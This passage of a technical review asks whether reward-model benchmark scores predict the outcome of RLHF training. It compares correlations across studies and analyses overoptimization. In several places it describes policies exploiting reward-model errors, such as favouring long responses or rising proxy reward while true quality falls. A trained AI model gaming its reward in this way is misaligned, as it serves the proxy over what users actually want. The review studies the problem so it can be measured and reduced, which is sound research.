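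One correct choice could easily be luck, and metric Y's probably was, since its correlation is 0. Selection regret is informative only when researchers average it over many sets of candidates and compare it with the regret of a random choice. If all the candidates are about equally good, even a useless metric has a low selection regret. Correlation is more useful for discarding the worst half of a large group or finding out which training methods tend to work.

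Wen and colleagues report a related figure, the mean reciprocal rank. A metric scores 1 if its top choice leads to the best policy, 1/2 if it leads to the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Like selection regret, this focuses on the top choice, but it ignores the size of the loss. In the table, choosing B would give a loss of 0.05 and a score of 1/2. If B's result were 0.20 instead, and C and D were lower still, the loss would be 0.70 and the score would still be 1/2.

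## When a model stands in for the true reward, which score predicts the outcome?

To test whether a score predicts the outcome of training, researchers need many reward models, a policy optimized for each, and a true reward to judge the policies. Wen and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in October 2024, using reward models in place of the true reward. Accuracy predicted the outcome moderately well, and the choice of test responses mattered at least as much as the choice of formula.

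### Ten reward models, each used as gold and as proxy

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs from public datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. The flips were nested, so a training set with 5% of its labels flipped would differ from one with 15% flipped on 10% of the labels. All ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. Wen and colleagues optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each reward model on the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench, by best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty. They measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench pairs that the gold model and the proxy ranked the same way. They measured the outcome with the normalized drop ratio, which is 1 when optimizing for the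 proxy yields as much gold reward as optimizing for the gold model.

The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The study also reports Kendall's coefficient, which was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. This means that the gold-proxy pair with the higher accuracy had the better outcome in about 83% of comparisons between two pairs under best-of-n and 73% under PPO. Choosing the most accurate of the nine proxies gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random choice.

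Outcomes still varied widely among proxies of similar accuracy. Swapping which of two reward models is the proxy and which is the gold model leaves accuracy unchanged, because the two agree equally often either way. Wen and colleagues found that the swap changed the drop ratio, so accuracy alone does not determine the outcome. Overoptimization also depended on the gold model. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, its score hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, but when 15% of its labels were flipped, its score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies.

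A KL penalty seemed to make PPO results easier to predict from reward model accuracy. In a separate comparison, the rank correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38, so accuracy became better at ordering the whole group and worse at identifying the best one. The main experiment used the same reward models, also without a penalty, and found a correlation of 0.61 rather than 0.48, so PPO correlations from ten reward models are evidently uncertain by 0.1 or more.

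### Which responses and prompts to test on

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on responses from the language model that will be optimized. Under best-of-n, Llama-3's own responses gave a rank correlation of 0.64, lower than responses from Mistral, Qwen2 or Vicuna (0.68 to 0.70) and lower than RewardBench's original mixture (0.75). Under PPO, Llama-3's responses gave the highest correlation, but only by a little (0.65, against 0.61 for the original mixture).

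The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. They attribute this to PPO optimizing harder, so that the policy writes responses that rank near the top, where the reward model's errors matter most.

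The subject of the prompts also mattered, at least for best-of-n. Accuracy on math prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation between math accuracy and math results was only 0.15, and safety accuracy was the best predictor in four of the five categories, including math. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all train the same policy.

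They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category. Rewording had little effect on the best-of-n correlation, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts rose. A developer who plans to use PPO therefore has reason to test the reward model on the prompts that will later be used to judge the policy.

### Correlation measures and calibration error

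Having five responses per prompt instead of two makes it possible to compare whole rankings. The table gives the rank correlation of several scores with the outcome.

| Score on the test set | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy over all pairs of five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pearson correlation with the gold scores | 0.663 | 0.685 |
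| Spearman rank correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Gold score of the proxy's favorite among the five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Accuracy measured with five responses per prompt predicted the outcome slightly better than accuracy measured with two. The more reliable benefit was stability. Across 64 resampled test sets, the standard deviation of the correlation between accuracy and the outcome fell from about 0.04 to less than 0.02. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the number of noisy comparisons was fixed, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit soon shrank, and they made no significant difference for PPO.

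The differences among the correlation measures are too small to interpret. For any one prompt, the Kendall correlation is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one. Apart from rare ties, it therefore contains the same information as accuracy over all pairs, so the gap between 0.671 and 0.686 must be mostly sampling noise. ξ has the highest figures, but it measures how far one ranking determines another, so it gives a perfectly reversed ranking the same value as a perfect one. It worked here because no proxy came close to reversing the gold ranking, but it would be dangerous to use for screening unknown reward models.

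All these correlations are also below the 0.75 found for best-of-n with RewardBench's original pairs, so changing the responses had a larger effect than changing the formula.

The Pearson correlation is the closest of these scores to a reward distance, since EPIC's distance is computed from it. With only two responses, the correlation is always 1 or −1, so its average gives no more information than accuracy.

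But averaging the correlation over prompts discards differences in the proxy's scale between prompts, which the distances keep. Suppose the gold model gives two responses scores of 1 and −1 on each of two prompts. A proxy gives 1 and −1 on the first prompt, but 10 and −10 on the second. The correlation is 1 on each prompt, but with one scale for both prompts, the combined correlation is 0.77 and the Pearson distance is 0.34. Such exaggeration can affect the results of PPO. Wen and colleagues averaged over prompts, so it remains unknown whether a distance with a common scale would have predicted those results better. An average over five sampled responses also gives no useful bound on regret.

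Every 300 training steps, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* standardizes the proxy and gold scores and then compares them. This tracks overoptimization as it happens, which is a different task from choosing a reward model in advance.

Calibration error is the average gap between the accuracy that a reward model's scores imply and its actual accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, a one-point lead implies being right 73% of the time. Calibration error predicted the outcome poorly, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. One reason may be that a useless reward model can be perfectly calibrated. If it gives every response almost the same score, its scores imply 50% accuracy, and it is right about half the time. Doubling every score also changes the calibration error but doesn't change which response best-of-n picks.

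Public reward models that are better calibrated also tend to be somewhat more accurate. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found an imperfect correlation between calibration rankings and overall RewardBench 2 rankings, and the correlation was weaker for math and precise instruction following. The comparison used benchmark scores and did not involve training policies.

### What flipped labels leave out

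Random label flips produce unusually simple errors. They make a reward model less reliable in general but don't give it a preference for long answers or confident mistakes. Because the flips were nested, the ten reward models formed a single sequence from clean to noisy. Candidate reward models in practice differ in many ways at once, so accuracy may order them less reliably.

Wen and colleagues also used best-of-n to compare reward models that differed in size or training data. In one test the reward models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in the other they were trained on different amounts of data. The correlation between accuracy and outcome was much lower in the second test, possibly because those reward models were so similar to one another.

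Another limitation is that the gold model, the proxies and the policy in the main experiment all began as the same 8-billion-parameter model, whereas gold models are usually much larger than their proxies, as Coste and colleagues note. Biases that all three inherited from the shared model would not show up as a loss, so the experiment is likely to underestimate regret. As a check outside this setting, Wen and colleagues used public reward models for best-of-32 sampling and had GPT-4o grade the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. RewardBench accuracy was again positively related to the outcome, and results again varied among reward models of similar accuracy.

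### The accuracy paradox

Also in 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, on QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points, and used three other reward models to judge the resulting policies.

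| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

In all three tasks, the highest-scoring policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but their measurements do not show a single mechanism. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness.

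The study's judges are a weakness because they were hardly more accurate than the best reward models being tested. They were wrong on 22% to 30% of their own test items, so the policy they scored highest may not have been the best one. Looking only at the winner also creates a statistical problem. If ten reward models produced equally good policies and chance decided the order, the most accurate would come first only 10% of the time. So if accuracy stops mattering above some level, we should expect the most accurate reward model not to win, even if higher accuracy never does harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one family of language models and one reward model architecture.

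Later results support the weaker version of the claim. Among eight strong reward models in *RewardBench 2*, the one with the lowest benchmark score (55.5) produced the best PPO policy. But all eight policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so a 13-point spread in benchmark accuracy made almost no difference. Wen and colleagues' experiments cover a wider range of reward model quality, and there the relationship between accuracy and policy performance is clearly positive. Higher accuracy does not guarantee a better policy, but there is little reason to prefer a less accurate reward model.

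### Better tests from better wrong answers

In 2025, Kim and colleagues instead kept the reward models fixed and varied the test. They used 14 public reward models, which avoids the artificial errors of label flipping, and math problems, where a program can check the outcome. Five of the 14 were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They judged 16 test designs by how well each predicted the degree of overoptimization, which itself predicted PPO results well (r² above 0.7).

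RewardBench's math section pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Kim and colleagues replaced the correct solutions and the wrong ones separately. The table gives r² with the degree of overoptimization when correct answers served as the true reward and the policy was MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a math model.

| Correct solution | Wrong solution from GPT-4 without RLHF | Wrong solution from a randomly chosen model |
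|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Neither change improved the test much alone, but together they turned a nearly useless test into a good one. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, while the wrong solutions from GPT-4 were long. A reward model could therefore do well on the original pairs by preferring short solutions, without recognizing the mistakes. Using several models to write the wrong solutions also tests the reward model on a wider range of mistakes.

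More comparisons raised r² further, to 0.94 when the correct solution had to outscore nine wrong ones. Adding responses that differed only in style did not help. Three wrong solutions in different styles gave an r² of 0.21, while three from different models gave 0.92. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier study by largely the same team, also found that one-to-many comparisons correlated with policy results much more strongly than RewardBench did.

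These gains are far larger than those Wen and colleagues got from adding responses, probably because Kim and colleagues started from a seriously flawed test. Both studies suggest choosing responses carefully before collecting more.

The design that best predicted overoptimization, with an r² of about 0.9, had an r² of 0.74 for PPO results, while another design exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They also note that requiring the right answer to beat every wrong one suits best-of-n better than PPO. However, they could run PPO with at most ten of the reward models. With ten, a 95% confidence interval around an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the drop from 0.9 could be due to chance.

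The approach partly carried over to other subjects. With nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, tests built from three right and three wrong responses predicted coding results better than existing benchmarks did. Their rank correlation with safety results was above 0.6, but r² was not significant. RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses, had a strong negative correlation with safety results.

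### Results from 2026

Newer experiments with public reward models have mostly found weaker correlations than Wen and colleagues did. For example, all the correlations in Shang and colleagues' study were below 0.4. Their reward models differed in training data and design, which may explain much of the gap. They also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently improve the predictions, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' result for Llama-3's own responses.

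Tests that match the intended use also have a modest advantage in counseling. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results in that domain, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The outcome measure was similarity to a reference counselor's wording, which is a narrow measure of good counseling.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges that check responses against written criteria, and their ranking depends on the test. One is an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its verdicts, and the other is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger judge was slightly ahead on general prompts (0.888 against 0.875 in weighted accuracy) but far behind on science questions (0.609 against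 0.835 on a measure that balances both kinds of error). When each judge supplied the reward for training a policy on science questions, the policy trained with the smaller judge scored higher (0.643 against 0.594). Only the science test predicted this order, but two judges are too few to establish a rule.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied reward models that explain their reasoning before choosing between two responses. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within one point of each other on three accuracy benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. The difference was in the reward models' explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy, compared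 with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if its explanation also matched a reference explanation. Across seven reward models, this stricter score correlated with the trained policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But much of that gap comes from one model, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published scores of the other six gives correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking explanations still looks better, and it revealed a failure that accuracy missed completely. However, it requires a trustworthy source of reference explanations, and here one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the references and judged whether the explanations matched them.

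## Do benchmark scores predict what users and downstream tests find?

Wen and colleagues judged policies with a second reward model, which may share the errors of the one being tested. Other researchers have compared benchmark scores with blind votes from users and with standard tests of language models.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. The second measures how well a reward model separates correct responses from incorrect ones, using 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each of nine popular reward models to find out which measures predict the outcome of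 training.

The nine policies were trained with DPO. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model ranked highest became the preferred response, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected one. The nine policies and the base model without DPO training then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

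| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Accuracy on correct answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
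| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The untrained base model scored 1178. The best policy scored 38 points higher, which means it would win about 55% of votes against the base model. Four of the nine policies scored 2 to 6 points below the base model. These differences are within the margin of error, so the votes show no detectable effect from training on those four reward models.

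Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the Arena score, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the categories in which each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one subject.

A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models that people voted on barely predicted how well the policy trained on it performed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human ranking of those models better than the other eight reward models did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and produced one of the weakest policies. A reward model can learn which language models people like without being able to tell a good response from a bad one by the same model. DPO depended on same-model comparisons here because all the responses came from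 Llama.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences in score may have had little to do with quality. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* gives some evidence for this, since scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for public reward models than for those trained for that paper.

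### How strong is a correlation of 0.77?

A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. More votes would have narrowed this interval very little, because the Arena scores were already accurate to about 10 points and spanned 44 points. The main source of uncertainty was the number of reward models.

PPE also reports 74 correlations, from seven measures on each of seven groups of prompts for human preferences and five measures on each of five tests for correct answers. A useless measure would reach a correlation of 0.77 by chance less than 1% of the time, but among 74 independent useless measures, at least one would reach it about 40% of the time. The actual measures overlap heavily, which lowers that figure, and accuracy is the standard measure rather than an obscure one that happened to do well. Still, the highest of many correlations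 is likely to be an overestimate.

In the published scores, overall accuracy on human preferences has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena score. Without the two Athene reward models, which are closely related, the correlation falls to 0.28. These two models share several developers with PPE, but this need not have biased the result, since the votes were blind.

Some of the agreement may also reflect a shared preference for long responses. A baseline that favors the longer response picked the human-preferred response in 59.8% of pairs, more often than three of the nine reward models did. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with accuracy on correct answers did not change.

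DPO ignores the size of the scores, so the design also favored measures of ranking. The reward models judged only responses from the starting policy, not the unfamiliar ones that a policy may write later in PPO training. The researchers acknowledge that PPO may require different things of a reward model.

### Strong prediction for best-of-n, little for PPO

*RewardBench 2* tested both best-of-n sampling and PPO. For best-of-n, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected one. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87. With 113 reward models, the confidence interval is narrow, about 0.82 to 0.91.

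Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain. Math scores predicted results in mathematics and coding well. Focus and Ties predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests measures the skills they cover.

The 0.87 figure applies to a fairly weak language model. The team also tried three stronger ones, but more of their 16 responses were correct, so the reward models had less to choose between. With these models, results on the different tests no longer correlated even with each other. Benchmark scores would probably be less predictive for a model that already does well on the tests.

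The team used PPO to train the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models, then measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
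| Deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on a different model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first group, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results was −0.26, but the PPO results varied too little for this to mean much. The correlation with best-of-16 results was 0.71, but it drops to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model.

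Part of this flatness may come from the team's choice to report the best checkpoint across several training settings for each reward model. A policy that kept improving and one that peaked early and then deteriorated could receive the same score. A developer who can detect the peak could stop there too, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps might find larger differences between reward models.

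The three deliberately weak reward models, trained on flipped preferences, led to much worse policies. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without these three. A benchmark can therefore appear to predict PPO results well because the experiment includes reward models that nobody would use.

### High scorers that trained poor policies

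The correlation turns negative because of the last two groups in the table. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. But PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the matched reward models.

To isolate the effect of the base model, the team trained reward models on the same data with the same settings, starting from either Tulu 3 8B SFT or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Tulu version scored 68.0 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 60.4. Two Llama versions scored higher on the benchmark, at 72.1 and 72.6, but their policies scored only 55.8 and 54.5. Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from the same pretrained model, so the mismatch came only from later training.

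The gap remained when the team reduced the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325. The mismatched reward models also scored highly on RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench.

Selection regret measures how many points a developer would lose by choosing a given reward model instead of the best one. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best for best-of-16 sampling, so its regret there was 0. For PPO, choosing it would have lost 6.2 points relative to the best policy, while a random choice would have lost 3.6 on average. Among the nine matched reward models, choosing the highest scorer would have lost only 0.9 points, but a random choice would have lost 0.6.

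The team therefore recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's data and training method to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the reward model itself. This advice is based on five mismatched reward models and one policy, and PPE's results suggest that it may not extend to DPO. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B belongs to the same model family as the policy in PPE's experiment, but training on it brought no improvement, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best policy.

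### Cultural awareness

A benchmark may predict better when its subject matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test with 8,576 items from ten cultures that covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. Each item has one response that fits the culture and three that other language models wrote from mismatched cultural information.

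With 20 reward models and best-of-16 sampling, CARB rankings correlated strongly with performance on three tests of cultural knowledge. Rankings from M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages, correlated weakly.

The policies were trained with 17 reward models using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results (a correlation of at least 0.77), while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

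The gap between the two correlations is better evidence for matching the subject than a high correlation alone, because both benchmarks scored the same 17 reward models. A wide range of quality among those models could inflate both correlations, but it would not easily explain such a large gap.

A possible weakness is that GPT-4o graded the responses on two of the three tests, partly for cultural relevance. Zhang and colleagues found that most reward models relied on superficial features, such as whether a response names the culture. If GPT-4o rewards the same features, some of the agreement between CARB scores and the trained policies' results could be spurious.

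### Personalization

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognize what an individual user wants. Both responses in each pair are good, but only one meets the user's stated needs. To see whether the benchmark predicts outcomes, the researchers used reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger model graded the results against each user's needs.

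They report four measures of agreement between the benchmark ranking and the ranking by results. Two of the four give very different impressions:

| Measure | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The comparison covered only six reward models, and the formula for NDCG explains most of the gap. NDCG assigns each reward model points according to its true rank, which here gave 63 to the best, 31 to the next, and then 15, 7, 3 and 1. NDCG adds up these points in the order the benchmark predicts, giving less weight to later positions, and divides by the total for the correct order. The best reward model has more points than the other five combined, so the score depends mostly on where the benchmark places it.

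Ordering six reward models at random gives an average NDCG of 0.70. A benchmark that ranks the best model first gets 0.90 even if it reverses the order of the others. If it orders the others at random, it gets 0.94 on average, which is higher than either of the reported values.

The benchmark ranked the best reward model, InternLM2-7B, first for both methods, which gives a selection regret of 0 for a developer who needs only one reward model. But a random order would rank the best of six first one time in six, and would reach a rank correlation of 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark's largest error was ranking InternLM2-1.8B last, with an accuracy of about 54%, although it came second in both experiments.

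The researchers argue that their rankings are reliable because they measured each reward model's accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject. This reduces the uncertainty in each score but does not make up for having only six reward models.

PPO may have added noise, since the researchers trained without a KL penalty. With one Skywork reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.12 to 0.04 on arts and from 0.14 to 0.02 on society. Two of the six policies ended with a lower average score than the untrained model. If some of these results reflect unstable training, no benchmark of reward models could have predicted them.

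### Results from late 2026

Recent benchmarks for AI agents report downstream results more often, but for very few reward models. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) used GRPO to train an agent to operate a phone, with four sources of reward. Accuracy here means the share of attempts that a judge correctly labels as successes or failures.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
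|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate judges produced better agents, though this ordering would arise by chance one time in twelve. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 was less likely to label a failed attempt as a success, and the agent trained with it did slightly better.

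*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge how well an agent's answers rest on evidence from several sources. An independent judge graded a search agent's work on 512 questions before and after training. The share of work in the top three of seven grades rose from 19% to 40% with the more accurate of two reward models, and to about 30% with the other. The researchers take this as support for their benchmark, but a benchmark that ranked the two reward models at random would match this order half the time.

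Other results are less favorable to benchmarks. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), the reward model that was best at choosing among 16 answers to hard questions about images scored worst on two recent benchmarks. But a very low benchmark score was a useful warning in the same study. One reward model had learned to distinguish human writing from model writing instead of good captions from bad ones, and it was right on only 36% of benchmark pairs. In all four tests, the captions it chose had more hallucinated content than captions chosen at random.

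*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a plateau like the one for PPO. On 12 simulated control tasks, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar quality. The policies learned from fixed recordings of earlier behavior, which may have limited how much a poor reward model could harm them.

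In their study of judges for science questions, Xie and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter classifier that was highly accurate on fixed examples. They inspected eight groups of four responses from its GRPO training and found that it gave nearly the same reward to every response in a group, which left the policy little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter version varied its rewards more and produced the best policy in the comparison.

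### What the studies agree on, by optimizer

The table gives the main correlations with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Optimizer | Reward models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
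| *RewardBench 2*, matched only | PPO | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 17 | At least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91, if 0.77 |

Most of these intervals are too wide to show that one benchmark predicts better than another. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, researchers need about 16 reward models to show that the true correlation is above 0.5, and about 75 to show it is above 0.7. PPE's improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to confirm with nine reward models.

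There is fairly strong evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* and CARB found a close relationship, and Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 with a reward model as the judge. This makes sense because best-of-n and an accuracy benchmark both require a reward model to pick the best of several existing responses.

For DPO, the only evidence is PPE's experiment. It points the same way, but the correlation depends heavily on the two Athene models.

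For PPO and GRPO, a very low score reliably signals a poor policy, but general benchmarks help little in choosing among reward models that are already good. CARB, the phone benchmark and the experiments by Shang and colleagues suggest that a test close to the intended task can do better, though each used at most 17 sources of reward. A developer also has to check whether the reward model suits the policy, because the mismatched reward models in *RewardBench 2* had excellent scores on every benchmark the team tried.

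## Why do equally accurate reward models produce different policies?

Two equally accurate reward models can misrank different responses, or they can rank responses identically but spread their scores differently. If a reward model's errors are simple random noise, accuracy alone determines how much a policy gains. The errors of real reward models differ from random noise in several ways, which helps explain why accuracy does not reliably predict regret.

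### When accuracy is enough

Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply under the simplest assumption about errors:

proxy reward = true reward + noise

The true rewards of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed, as is the noise, which is independent of the true reward. The correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward is 1 when there is no noise and approaches 0 as the noise grows.

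The reward model ranks two random responses correctly if the difference in their proxy rewards has the same sign as the difference in their true rewards. These two differences also have a correlation of ρ. Suppose we plot many pairs of responses on axes that make the cloud of points round. Each difference is positive on one side of a line through the center. The two lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ), and the reward model is wrong about the pairs in the two wedges between them. The wedges take up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so

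accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues left this as an integral and solved it numerically, but the two expressions are equal.

A response can score highly on the proxy because it is good or because its noise is positive. With normal distributions, a response whose proxy score is c above average has a true reward that is, on average, ρ²c above average. Under best-of-n sampling, selecting by the proxy raises true reward ρ times as much as selecting by the true reward does, so the normalized drop ratio is ρ for every n.

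| Accuracy | ρ (also the normalized drop ratio) | Share of proxy gain that is real | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 98% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.03 |

In this model, accuracy, the Pearson distance and the best-of-n result all depend only on ρ, so all three would rank any set of reward models in the same order. The true reward never falls as n increases, but some of the proxy gain is always illusory, an effect Wen and colleagues call the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

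Their experiments did not fit this model well. When they plotted accuracy against the real share of the gain under best-of-n sampling, some reward models fell far from the predicted curve. Two results described earlier don't fit the model either. The drop ratio changed when the gold model and the proxy swapped roles, even though swapping them leaves ρ unchanged, and the gold score sometimes fell as n increased. Wen and colleagues suspect that other forms of Goodhart's law were involved.

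### Rare large errors and errors that a policy can learn

Very large errors are extremely rare under normal noise. Suppose instead that a reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly but gives a random 1% a bonus large enough to rank them above all the others. It misorders a pair only when the worse response alone has the bonus, so its accuracy is 99%. Best-of-100 sampling with this model loses 56% of the possible gain, because 63% of the sets of 100 responses contain at least one with the bonus. With normal noise and the same accuracy, the loss would be less than 0.1%.

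The loss can be even greater if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from error. As n increases, the gain in true reward eventually shrinks toward zero, while the proxy score keeps rising.

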